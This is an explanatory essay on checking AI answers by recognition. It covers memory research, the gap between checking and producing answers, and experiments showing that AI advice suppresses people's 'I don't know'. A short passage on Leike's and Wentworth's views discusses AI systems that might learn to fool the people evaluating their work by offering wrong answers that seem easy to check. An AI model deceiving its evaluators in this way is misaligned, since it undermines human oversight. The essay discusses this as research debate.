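# Checking AI answers by recognition: when judging a suggested answer is easier than producing one

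## Why recognising an answer is easier than recalling it

People can often tell that an answer is right even when they could not have come up with it, and many now use this ability to check what an AI tells them. For example, someone may remember that a film they saw years ago was about a man who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body, but not remember its title. They describe the film to a chatbot, which suggests *Memento*, and they recognise the title at once and see no need to look it up.

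The person in the example remembered the film's plot but could not recall its name. Recall means producing an answer from memory before anyone has shown it. Recognition, which worked here, means judging whether a suggested answer is right. Until somebody checks it, *Memento* is just a candidate answer. A recognition check means accepting or rejecting a candidate using only what one already knows, whereas looking in a film database would be an external check. Recognition checks are for people with partial knowledge, who know enough to judge some candidates but too little to answer the question unaided.

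Much of the evidence on why checking by recognition works comes from memory experiments done decades before chatbots. The same experiments showed cases where it does not work.

### Search, then decide

The usual explanation is that recall takes two steps: the person searches memory until something comes up, then decides whether it is what they were after. In the film case, the search might bring up *Insomnia*, another Christopher Nolan film from about the same time, which the person rejects because it is about a detective in Alaska who cannot sleep. Recognition needs only the second step, since the chatbot has already supplied a candidate. On this account, recognition often succeeds where recall has failed because it doesn't depend on the person's own search.

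The account fits what people still know when recall fails. *Metamemory* (Koriat, 1998), a review of research on how people judge their own knowledge, describes a classic study in which Brown and McNeill gave people the definition of a word and asked for the word. Those who said it was on the tip of their tongue could still give details such as its first letter or number of syllables. Koriat and a colleague later found that such details were more often correct when people reported a word on the tip of the tongue than when they said they did not know it. Someone who can't produce the word from its first letter and syllable count can still use them to reject a candidate that starts with the wrong letter.

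The deciding step can draw on two sorts of evidence. Familiarity is a quick sense of having met something before, without remembering where or when. Recollection is remembering the particulars, which is slower and takes some effort. *Memento* may simply sound familiar, or the person may remember the Polaroids, the scenes that run in reverse order and the friend who had to explain the ending on the way home. Memory researchers still argue over whether these are two separate processes or weaker and stronger forms of one, but the distinction is useful for checking answers either way. A wrong answer such as *Insomnia* can feel right just because the person has seen the title on a poster, whereas remembering the Polaroids connects the title *Memento* to this particular film.

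In much memory research, "recognition" means judging whether a word was on a list that the participant studied earlier in the session. A recognition check instead involves judging whether a suggested answer to a question is correct. Experiments with general-knowledge questions are therefore a closer match, and the first important ones date from 1965.

### Hart's feeling-of-knowing experiments

The psychologist J. T. Hart wanted to find out whether people are right when they cannot produce an answer but insist they would know it if they saw it. He reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965).

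Hart's procedure has three steps, and dozens of later studies have copied it. People first try to answer general-knowledge questions from memory, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the answer. Then they take a multiple-choice test on the same questions, where the options for this one are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart found that when people could not recall an answer, their feeling of knowing was a relatively accurate guide to whether they would recognise it.

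The baseline score on such a test with four options is 25%, because someone guessing at random picks Jupiter one time in four.

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, used the same design with 32 students at the University of Washington, and their results are easy to compare with that baseline. Each student answered questions on a computer, such as the name of Socrates' most famous student, until they had missed 21. The computer checked only the first three letters, so later spelling mistakes did not count as misses. Students got 41% of the questions right at this stage. They then took a four-option test on nine of the questions they had missed and picked the right answer 49% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 55%).

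So on questions that had just defeated them, the students did about twice as well as chance. How much knowledge is that? Suppose, crudely, that a student either recognises the answer or guesses blindly among the four options, and call the share they recognise *k*. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.49

which gives *k* = 0.32. On that assumption the students could recognise roughly a third of the answers they had been unable to recall, and the other right picks, 17 in every 100 questions, were luck.

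The assumption is too crude, though, because people can also arrive at the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, as Nelson and colleagues point out. Someone who knows that Earth and Venus are relatively small planets has only Pluto and Jupiter left, and can guess correctly half the time without recognising the answer. Some of the 49% probably comes from this. People can't do the same when an AI suggests a single answer, because there are no other options to rule out.

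The students' predictions were modestly accurate. They compared the missed questions three at a time and chose the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise, and these choices produced a ranking. The correlation between a question's rank and later success on it averaged 0.29 on gamma, a measure that runs from −1 to 1. This means that when a student later got one missed question right and another wrong, the student had ranked the first one higher about 65 times in 100, leaving ties aside, compared with 50 by chance. This is typical of such studies. Koriat, reviewing three decades of them, describes the correlations as generally not very high but still sizable.

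To explain why the feeling of knowing is accurate at all, Hart proposed that memory includes a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the search for it fails. Koriat instead favours the view that people infer that they know the answer, mostly without noticing, from how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind as they think about it. This view better explains the feeling's mistakes. In several experiments, people reported stronger feelings of knowing when they had recently seen some of the question's words in an unrelated task. Seeing those words should not affect a monitor that detects the answer directly.

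If people choose an answer largely by comparing candidates with the fragments they remember, they should choose better when those fragments are more accurate. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, took 26 people through Hart's three steps and also asked them what they could report about each answer they couldn't recall. The more accurate these reports were, the better people did at recognising the answer. The study is small, but its result fits this explanation.

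### When people fail to recognise what they can recall

People sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall, which contradicts a strict reading of the two-stage account. On that reading, recall already includes the deciding step, so anyone who can recall an item must also be able to recognise it. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) had 16 psychology students learn a list of 48 word pairs perfectly, then tested them on the second word of each pair by itself, with no time limit. They failed to recognise about a tenth of the words.

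In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson published the procedure that made this finding famous, under the name recognition failure of recallable words. Participants study pairs of words, such as glue and chair, an example from *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984). Later they see chair without its partner and judge whether they studied it. (In the best-known version, they have just written the word down themselves because another word brought it to mind.) Finally, they see glue and try to recall what went with it. Quite often they recall chair, even though they failed to recognise it a few minutes earlier.

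How often depends on how good their recognition is overall. Tulving and a colleague, Wiseman, put together 40 conditions from 12 experiments of this kind. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, reproduces the curve that fits them:

P(Rn | Rc) = P(Rn) + 0.5 [P(Rn) − P(Rn)²]

Here people recognise a share P(Rn) of all the words, and a share P(Rn | Rc) of the words they recall. On the strict two-stage account, P(Rn | Rc) should always be 100%. On the curve, people who recognise half of all the words recognise only 62.5% of the ones they can recall.

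Those findings concern word lists learned in a laboratory. Muter's 1978 experiment matters more here because it tested what people already knew. He gave 54 students a sheet with 32 surnames. Half belonged to people who were famous before 1950, and half were lures, or wrong items mixed in. The students circled the names they recognised as famous. A few pages later, they got each famous person's first name and a short description, and filled in the surname. They had failed to circle 53.4% of the surnames they now supplied correctly. Nearly every student missed at least one name in this way, and overall the students recalled more of the famous surnames than they had recognised.

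For example, a student might see the name Cooper, think of a neighbour or of nobody in particular, and move on. When the same student then reads "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*, James Fenimore", Cooper is the obvious answer.

The principle behind this, which Tulving called encoding specificity, is that memory retrieval works better when the information present at learning is present again at retrieval. Lancaster University's *Encoding specificity*, a short glossary entry, gives the example of someone who memorises the word "tree" as part of "apple tree" and is then worse at recognising it in "family tree". On this view, showing people the answer is only one way of prompting their memory, and another prompt sometimes works better. People learned what they know about Cooper the novelist together with his books and his first names, and the surname alone supplies neither.

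Muter's second experiment, from 1984, suggests a narrower reading. He gave 24 students a similar test, but only half of the famous surnames were ordinary ones like Cooper. The others were rare ones like Kierkegaard, which most North Americans will have known as the name of one person at most. The students recognised 45.8% of the ordinary names and 47.4% of the rare ones. But of the names they later recalled, they had failed to recognise about 35% of the ordinary ones and 1.4% of the rare ones. That 1.4% was two cases, one student who missed Atatürk and another who missed Curie.

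Muter takes this as support for a revised two-stage account, in which recognising a word also requires a little retrieval. The word has to call up the right entry in memory, and Cooper has many entries while Kierkegaard has one. He grants that encoding specificity can accommodate the result, but objects that it does not explain why rare names should behave differently. In Tulving's favour, he and Watkins had found the usual recognition failures with words that have only one dictionary meaning, such as cactus and handshake. Muter replies that there is more than one kind of handshake. On both accounts, people miss a right answer when it reaches them without the context that would call up what they know about it.

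This is fairly good news for someone checking an AI's answer. They asked the question, so they have it in mind when they read the answer, and "James Fenimore Cooper wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*" contains nearly all the information Muter's students had when they successfully recalled a name. Recognition failure should therefore be rarer than it was with his list of bare surnames, although none of these experiments tested this. The risk is greater when the AI returns a bare list of names or terms and the person scans it for one that seems familiar.

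### One candidate and no answer key

In other respects, an AI's answer is harder to judge than any answer in these experiments. Hart's participants always had the right answer in front of them, so they could compare the options, rule some out and trust that one of the rest was correct. A chatbot usually offers only one answer, and if it is wrong, the user has no right answer to compare it with.

The guessing baseline also changes. A person who knows nothing and accepts every candidate will be right exactly as often as the AI, whether that is 95% of the time or 40%. Right answers therefore don't prove that checking helped. Checking helps only if people accept a larger share of the right candidates than of the wrong ones, so both rates have to be measured.

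Muter's sheets of surnames are closer to the AI case than Hart's test is, because people had to judge each name separately. In 1984 his students accepted 45.8% of the famous ordinary names and 14.9% of the ordinary lures. They accepted 47.4% of the famous rare names and 5.4% of the rare lures. So they could tell famous names from lures, but they missed more than half of the famous ones. The lures were also easy. For the 1978 test, Muter chose his lures "quite arbitrarily", requiring only that they not be in the dictionary he used, and picked names such as Ash, Bedford and Turnbull.

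A language model produces text that is likely to follow the question, so its wrong answers tend to be the right sort of thing. If it gets Nicaragua's currency (the córdoba) wrong, it is more likely to suggest Costa Rica's colón than the rouble. Nelson and colleagues note that recognition tests get harder the more the wrong options resemble the right one, and that what counts as resemblance probably varies from person to person. Someone who once changed money in Costa Rica and half remembers the notes knows more about the region than most people do, but might wrongly accept the colón because it is familiar. The suggested answer also comes in a well-made sentence, perhaps with a date or a bit of history, and people can mistake how easily it reads for a sign that they already knew it.

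Hart also had an answer key and could count every wrong choice, whereas nobody checks the choice of the person who accepted *Memento*. If the chatbot had named a different film and it had felt just as right, they would have been just as satisfied, and would remember it, if at all, as another time they knew the answer when they saw it.

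## Deciding whether a question is easier to check than to answer

The person who accepted *Memento* could recognize the title as right because they remembered the film. For many questions, people have nothing comparable to check an answer against. So before relying on a recognition check, it helps to ask what could confirm a right answer from the AI.

People can check the film title by comparing it with what they remember. They can check some other answers without remembering anything about them. Anyone who asks for the prime factors of 8,633, for example, can multiply the factors they get and see whether the result is 8,633, even if the number is new to them. Sometimes, though, they need an outside source. If a traveller asks whether the island ferry runs on Sundays, yes and no are equally believable, and the operator may have changed the timetable last month.

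Multiplying the factors is an external check because it tests the answer by calculation, not from memory. It is unusually convenient, though, because the question and answer together contain everything the person needs.

Many questions draw on more than one of these. A crossword answer has to fit the squares and the crossing letters, which anyone can check, and the clue, which takes some knowledge. A chatbot's answer may also contain several claims. If it adds that *Memento* had two Oscar nominations, recognising the title doesn't confirm the nominations.

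### Factoring 8,633

Someone with only a pencil can find the prime factors of 8,633 by trial division, dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one goes in exactly. They can stop at the square root, about 92.9, because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. There are 24 primes below 92.9, and the search takes all 24 divisions because the first one that goes in exactly is the last, 89.

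Someone who already has the candidate answer 89 × 97 needs one multiplication:

89 × 97 = 8,900 − 267 = 8,633

To check that 89 and 97 are prime, they can divide each by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which is still much less work than the search.

The gap between checking factors and finding them widens quickly as numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on that difficulty.

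Factoring, posed as a yes-or-no question, belongs to a large class of problems that computer scientists call NP. In these problems, every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. For example, 89 is a certificate for "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Here, "quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP includes a class called P, which contains the problems that a computer can answer that quickly without a certificate.

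Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems lie outside P, and so are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced faster algorithms for an NP problem that asks whether any setting of a group of on/off switches satisfies a list of conditions. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains that even if those results hold up, they would not settle whether P equals NP.

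Most factual questions fall outside this theory. A certificate has to work from the question alone, and a description of the plot doesn't imply that the film is called *Memento*, since Nolan could have chosen another title. The theory also describes how the work grows as questions get longer, whereas the traveller has one short question about one ferry. They need a fact that calculation can't supply. So the theory gives no reason to think that a film title or a ferry time is easier to check than to find. If checking is easier, that is because of what the person remembers or can look up.

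### Where checking gets no easier

Checking an answer by recognition is no easier than producing one if the person never knew the fact. Someone who has never read about when Paraguay introduced its currency, the guaraní, will find 1943 and 1953 equally plausible, and will accept a wrong answer as readily as the right one.

It is less obvious whether a list is easier to check than to produce, because recognition can confirm each item but not that the list is complete. Suppose someone asks which US states begin with M, and the AI lists Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi and Montana. Most Americans will recognise that all of these are right, but to notice that Missouri is missing, they have to recall it, which is what they were hoping to avoid.

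Claims that something does not exist have the same problem. It takes a second to confirm that a US state has a J in its name when the answer given is "New Jersey", but confirming that no state has a Q means going through all fifty. Similarly, if an AI correctly reports that 8,641 is prime, the user still has to do all 24 divisions to check it. Cook describes the difficulty by asking how you would know that you had looked hard enough.

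Eurasia Review describes a case in which proving that an answer was the best possible took more than a year. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 map units long. Anyone with the data could check that length by adding up the distances, but confirming that the trip was the shortest possible required proving that no shorter one exists. By June, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69. They closed the gap in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine, and so proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

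Extra evidence sometimes makes checking the easier task again. Cook points out that a certificate proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of work to produce but is quick to check, and that some optimisation methods supply similar proof that their solution is the best. Everyday claims that something doesn't exist rarely come with such proof.

A long argument can be hard to check even when each step is easy. If someone asks how much tax they owe, they might get a page of working in which one line uses last year's allowance. The total looks reasonable, and they don't know which line they need to check to catch the mistake. If an argument has 200 steps and one flaw, a reader who checks 20 steps at random has a one in ten chance of checking the flawed step, and may not notice the flaw even then.

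Research mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. In early 2026 AI companies tried their models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that the mathematicians who set them had already solved. OpenAI, which entered one of its models, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten, but also produced thousands of pages of garbage, sometimes with the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

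### Tests that can only refute

A check can also be quick because it is weak. The last digits of 89 and 97 are 9 and 7, which multiply to 63, so 89 × 97 must end in 3, as 8,633 does. This test rules out most wrong pairs of factors, but not 79 × 107. That pair also passes casting out nines, which compares the remainders after division by nine, even though 79 × 107 is 8,453. Both tests can show that an answer is wrong, but only the full multiplication can also confirm that an answer is right.

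Partial knowledge mostly supplies tests that can only refute. Someone who remembers that their film was by Christopher Nolan and came out in the early 2000s can reject *Inception*, but *Insomnia* passes. The questions used so far compare like this:

| Question | What could refute an answer | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Which film was it? | It came out after the person saw theirs | Remembering particular scenes along with the title |
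| What are the prime factors of 8,633? | Last digits that don't give a 3 | One multiplication, plus a few divisions to show the factors are prime |
| Does the ferry run on Sundays? | For "yes", a memory of being stranded there last Sunday | The current timetable |
| When did Paraguay introduce the guaraní? | A year before Paraguay was a country | A reliable reference work |
| Which US states begin with M? | Thinking of one that is missing | Going through all fifty |
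| Does any US state have a Q in its name? | For "no", thinking of one that does | Going through all fifty |
| How much tax do I owe? | A total larger than the person's income | Checking every line, and the rules behind it |

Every question in the table has some easy way to catch a bad answer. This may be part of why checking seems so much easier than answering, since people remember the times they spotted an error immediately. Confirming that an answer is right is easy only for the first two questions. For the lists of states and the tax bill, it takes nearly as much work as answering from scratch. Passing a test counts in an answer's favour only if wrong answers would usually fail it, and a chatbot's plausible mistakes will often pass a weak test.

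### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

Bob Carpenter uses chatbots to write code for plotting data. He knows the tools but can never remember the exact commands, and when a chatbot supplies them, he can verify that they are correct. *Generate but verify*, a post on Gelman's statistics blog (Gelman, 2025), quotes his account as a reply to the economist Gary Smith, who has argued that chatbots are useless for questions of fact because people who know the answer don't need to ask and people who don't know it can't trust what they get.

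Smith is right about the guaraní, but his argument leaves out partial knowledge, which Carpenter has. Code also does something when Carpenter runs it, so he can combine what he knows with this property of the answer.

Gelman's readers disagreed, and the type of work seems to explain some of the disagreement. One asks Claude for database queries and finds that they are usually wrong but laid out so clearly that the errors are quick to spot. Another finds that carefully verifying reasonable-sounding text takes much more work than writing it. As with the tax bill, each statement has to be checked separately, because errors are not visible in a smooth paragraph.

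Cook, a mathematical consultant, argues more broadly that it is acceptable for an AI to be unreliable when checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Besides factoring, he cites differential equations, where a student can test a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation, however they found it. In these examples, a property of the answer confirms it. They don't cover the film or the ferry, and Cook makes an exception for claims that no solution exists.

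In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to solve, and adding two 900-digit numbers as one where checking takes about as long as doing the sum. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. He notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a competition problem. Likewise, a printed list of the fifty states makes it much easier to check a list of those that begin with M.

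His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He says it works best when people agree on what a good answer is and can check many answers quickly, with little error, and rank them by quality. But the law is about what the people training the AI can check, and they may have resources the user lacks. A company with a reference work can grade a million answers about the dates of currencies, while a user who asks about the guaraní still can't tell whether 1943 or 1953 is right.

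Jan Leike relies on the asymmetry more than any of them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he worked on AI safety at OpenAI, he defends a plan to have AI systems do research on making AI safe while people, with AI assistance, evaluate the results. The plan saves time only if evaluating this research is easier than doing it. Leike argues that it is, because evaluation is easier than generation in many other fields. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

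His most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in all. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

That is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's usual rate, two committees choosing at random would agree

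0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the time. The real committees therefore got about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They did better with the strongest papers, agreeing 94% of the time on accepting them. But agreement doesn't show that a paper is right, since two committees can miss the same hidden flaw, and a reviewer who spends three hours on a paper is not trying to check every step.

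The balance between the hours spent producing work and the hours spent checking it has also changed since Leike wrote. The software researcher Martin Monperrus observes that an AI can now produce a paper in minutes, while reviewers still spend hours on each one. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." This matters less to someone with a question of their own, who only needs checking to take less effort than finding the answer themselves. A journal receiving thousands of papers has to keep up with how fast other people can produce them.

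Leike acknowledges exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of dietary supplements cannot test the contents without a laboratory, and the market often fills up with poor products, as one would expect if every buyer were in the position of the person asking about the guaraní. Leike also allows that code may be easier to rewrite than to check if the checker can't safely run it.

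John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, thinks it is a mistake to assume that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he argues that people get this idea from thinking about NP. Because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving for those problems.

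His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy, since the program can just print one word and end. Checking whether a given program stops can be hard, and Alan Turing proved that no method works for every program. For instance, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop only if it finds one.

One of the replies gives a simpler example. If the task is to name a number that is the product of two primes, it is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and answer "8,633". Someone who sees only "8,633" has to factor it to check the answer. Checking was easy in the earlier example with the same number because the answer included the factors, which are missing here.

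Several replies generalise this point, saying that the person who claims a program stops should say why, and that anyone who gets an answer they can't check can ask for one they can. This works for several of the example questions. A user can ask for the factors, or for the rule behind each line of the tax calculation. For the states beginning with M, they can ask the AI to list all fifty states in alphabetical order. Then they can count to fifty, see whether they recognise each name as a state, and pick out the Ms without having to recall any. This works less well for the guaraní, because the chatbot can supply a reference, which the user then has to look up.

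Wentworth replies that someone may be trying to fool the checker, and an adversary would look for wrong answers that seem easy to check. He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. His critic answers that a flaw is usually quite easy to verify once someone has pointed it out, so AI systems could help by finding flaws for people to confirm. Another reader objects that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left.

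The example questions support Wentworth's view that checking is not generally easier than answering. Checking is far easier for the factors of 8,633, about as hard as answering for the Q question, and impossible for the guaraní question without a source. His critics are right, though, that people can often choose which kind of answer they accept. Deliberate deception is less of a worry when someone asks about a film than it is in Leike's plan, which relies on people judging the work of systems that might have learned to fool them. Leike expects models to learn to do so at some point.

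### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an AI model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and kept the results it thought significant. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

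A Lean proof makes a long argument easier to check, more like the factors of 8,633, because a machine can test whether it is correct. This works even if no human could have found the proof or can follow it. Readers have to look for flaws in the other proofs themselves, and OpenAI acknowledges that those proofs may contain errors.

The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company also revised 14 others. A sign error is the kind of flaw Wentworth's critic had in mind, because it is easy to confirm once somebody has found it. But three withdrawals out of 722 are little evidence of how many errors remain, since nobody had checked all the rest. Andrew Sutherland,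 a mathematician at MIT quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

Expertise did not always make an answer easier to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved and tried to read the paper. He found it unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. He knew a great deal about the problem, but the way the paper was written gave him little chance to use that knowledge.

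A Lean check confirms that a proof's steps establish the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one the mathematicians had in mind. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with both a written paper and a Lean proof in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore does not show that the paper's argument is correct, and somebody who understands the Navier–Stokes problem still has to read the formal statement and recognise it as the same question.

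## Committing to an answer, or to "I don't know", before reading the AI's

Someone who has decided that they know enough to check an AI's answer still has to choose when to read it. Suppose they ask what colour the team wears in the football film *Bend It Like Beckham*, which they saw once. The kit is white and red, but the chatbot answers bright yellow with black trim, and that sounds about right to them. Having read the answer, they can no longer find out whether they would have said yellow themselves. If they had first written down "white, I think", they would have noticed the disagreement.

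### Hindsight bias and anchoring

People who have learned an answer tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the best-known evidence is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave each group a different ending to the war: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everybody then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, based on the passage.

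In one run of the experiment, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The effect also appeared when the reported ending was false. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several classes of students. In all 24, students who had read an ending gave it a higher chance than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

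Learning how a war ended might be a good reason to change one's mind about how likely that ending was, so Fischhoff's second experiment is more relevant to checking answers. He gave students an ending and asked them to respond as they would have if they had not known it. They mostly couldn't, and their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known.

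People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher chance than they had.

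FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failed ones. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures, a preregistered study from 2025, concluded that the original result does not replicate well. So 10.8 points may be a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

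An answer can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. As one explanation for his results, Fischhoff considers that people may start from a probability of 100% for the ending they have just read and not lower it enough. He thinks it more likely that they immediately fit the ending into what else they know about the event, without noticing. Either would make it harder for someone to tell whether they already knew what a chatbot has just told them.

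### The Marcoccia experiments

People can also commit to "I don't know", but they do this much less often when an AI's answer is available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Shaw and Nave had already found that people who consult an AI that makes mistakes become less accurate and more confident, but had not measured how often people declined to answer.

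All the participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, including the *Beckham* kit, the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would probably make something up. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, and its answers were nearly always wrong. Asenath has a cat, but the model's answers included a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

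In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to the model before answering, and the rest had no AI. Everyone could decline to answer. The researchers counted a blank or "I don't know" as suspending judgment, but counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer. People without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, and people with it on 6%. Because the model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, the researchers repeated the experiment with replies saved from the first one (Study 1b). In the repeat, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

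In the other three studies, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. Studies 3 and 4 reminded them of these payments at every question, and Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer whether or not people wanted it. The table gives results as percentages of the questions.

| Study | People | Money at stake | Suspended judgment, no AI | Suspended judgment, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
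|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Advice that people hadn't asked for had about the same effect as advice they could request. This matters for people whose search engine puts an AI summary above the results, since they may read an answer before they have thought about the question.

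The wrong advice replaced right answers as well as "I don't know". In Study 4, with no money at stake, people without AI got 27 questions in 100 right and 38 wrong, and declined to answer 35. People who saw the AI's answers got 7 right and 92 wrong, and declined 1. That is about 53 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, of which roughly 33 replaced "I don't know" and 20 replaced right answers. The last 20 are the most worrying for recognition checks, because people could have got those questions right without seeing the AI's answer.

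The people in Study 4 scored 7.2%, hardly better than if they had copied the AI every time. Copying every reply would have scored about 5.6%, because one of the three saved replies about the turtle said it was green, which the researchers' answer key accepts.

They were also much surer of themselves. In Study 2, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, the average was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

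Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions with money at stake, down from 5.44 without it. In Study 3, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53. In all three studies, people with AI also got more questions right when money was at stake. But they still answered far too often. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 50% sure. In Study 4, people who saw the AI's advice with money at stake were right on 14% of questions and wrong on 79%, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. People with no AI would have lost about 4 cents.

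Advice usually has less influence than this. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, people in experiments on advice typically move only about a third of the way from their own answer towards an adviser's, even when going halfway would make them more accurate. Researchers call this proportion the weight of advice, one of several measures described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025):

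weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a film came out in 1997, hears that it was 2000 and settles on 1998, the weight is 1/3. Calculating the weight requires a first answer, so the people in those experiments already had one when the advice arrived. Marcoccia's participants didn't need to have an answer first. That may explain part of the difference, though people may also trust an AI more than another person, or find its fluent answers more convincing.

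The researchers got these results with an adviser they chose because it was unusually bad. In July 2026 they put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the three correctly identified the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they got most of the other questions right. With any of them, people who replaced "I don't know" with the AI's answer would usually have done better.

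People have to decide whether to trust an AI before they know whether it is right, so someone who has found chatbots reliable has a good reason to follow one even when it turns out to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. The experiments do show that most participants did not realize, from the answers or from their own memories of the films, that this AI was different. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether an AI that is usually right would make "I don't know" as rare. All six questions were about films, and none of the studies asked people to settle on an answer before they saw the AI's.

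### How to answer first

Writing one line on paper is enough to commit to an answer before reading the AI's. For the *Beckham* question, it might be "white, maybe some red, 60%". The percentage can be rough, since its purpose is to make the person take more notice when the AI contradicts something they were fairly sure of than when it contradicts a hunch. Someone with no idea writes "don't know", so they can tell later that whatever they believe about the kit came from the AI.

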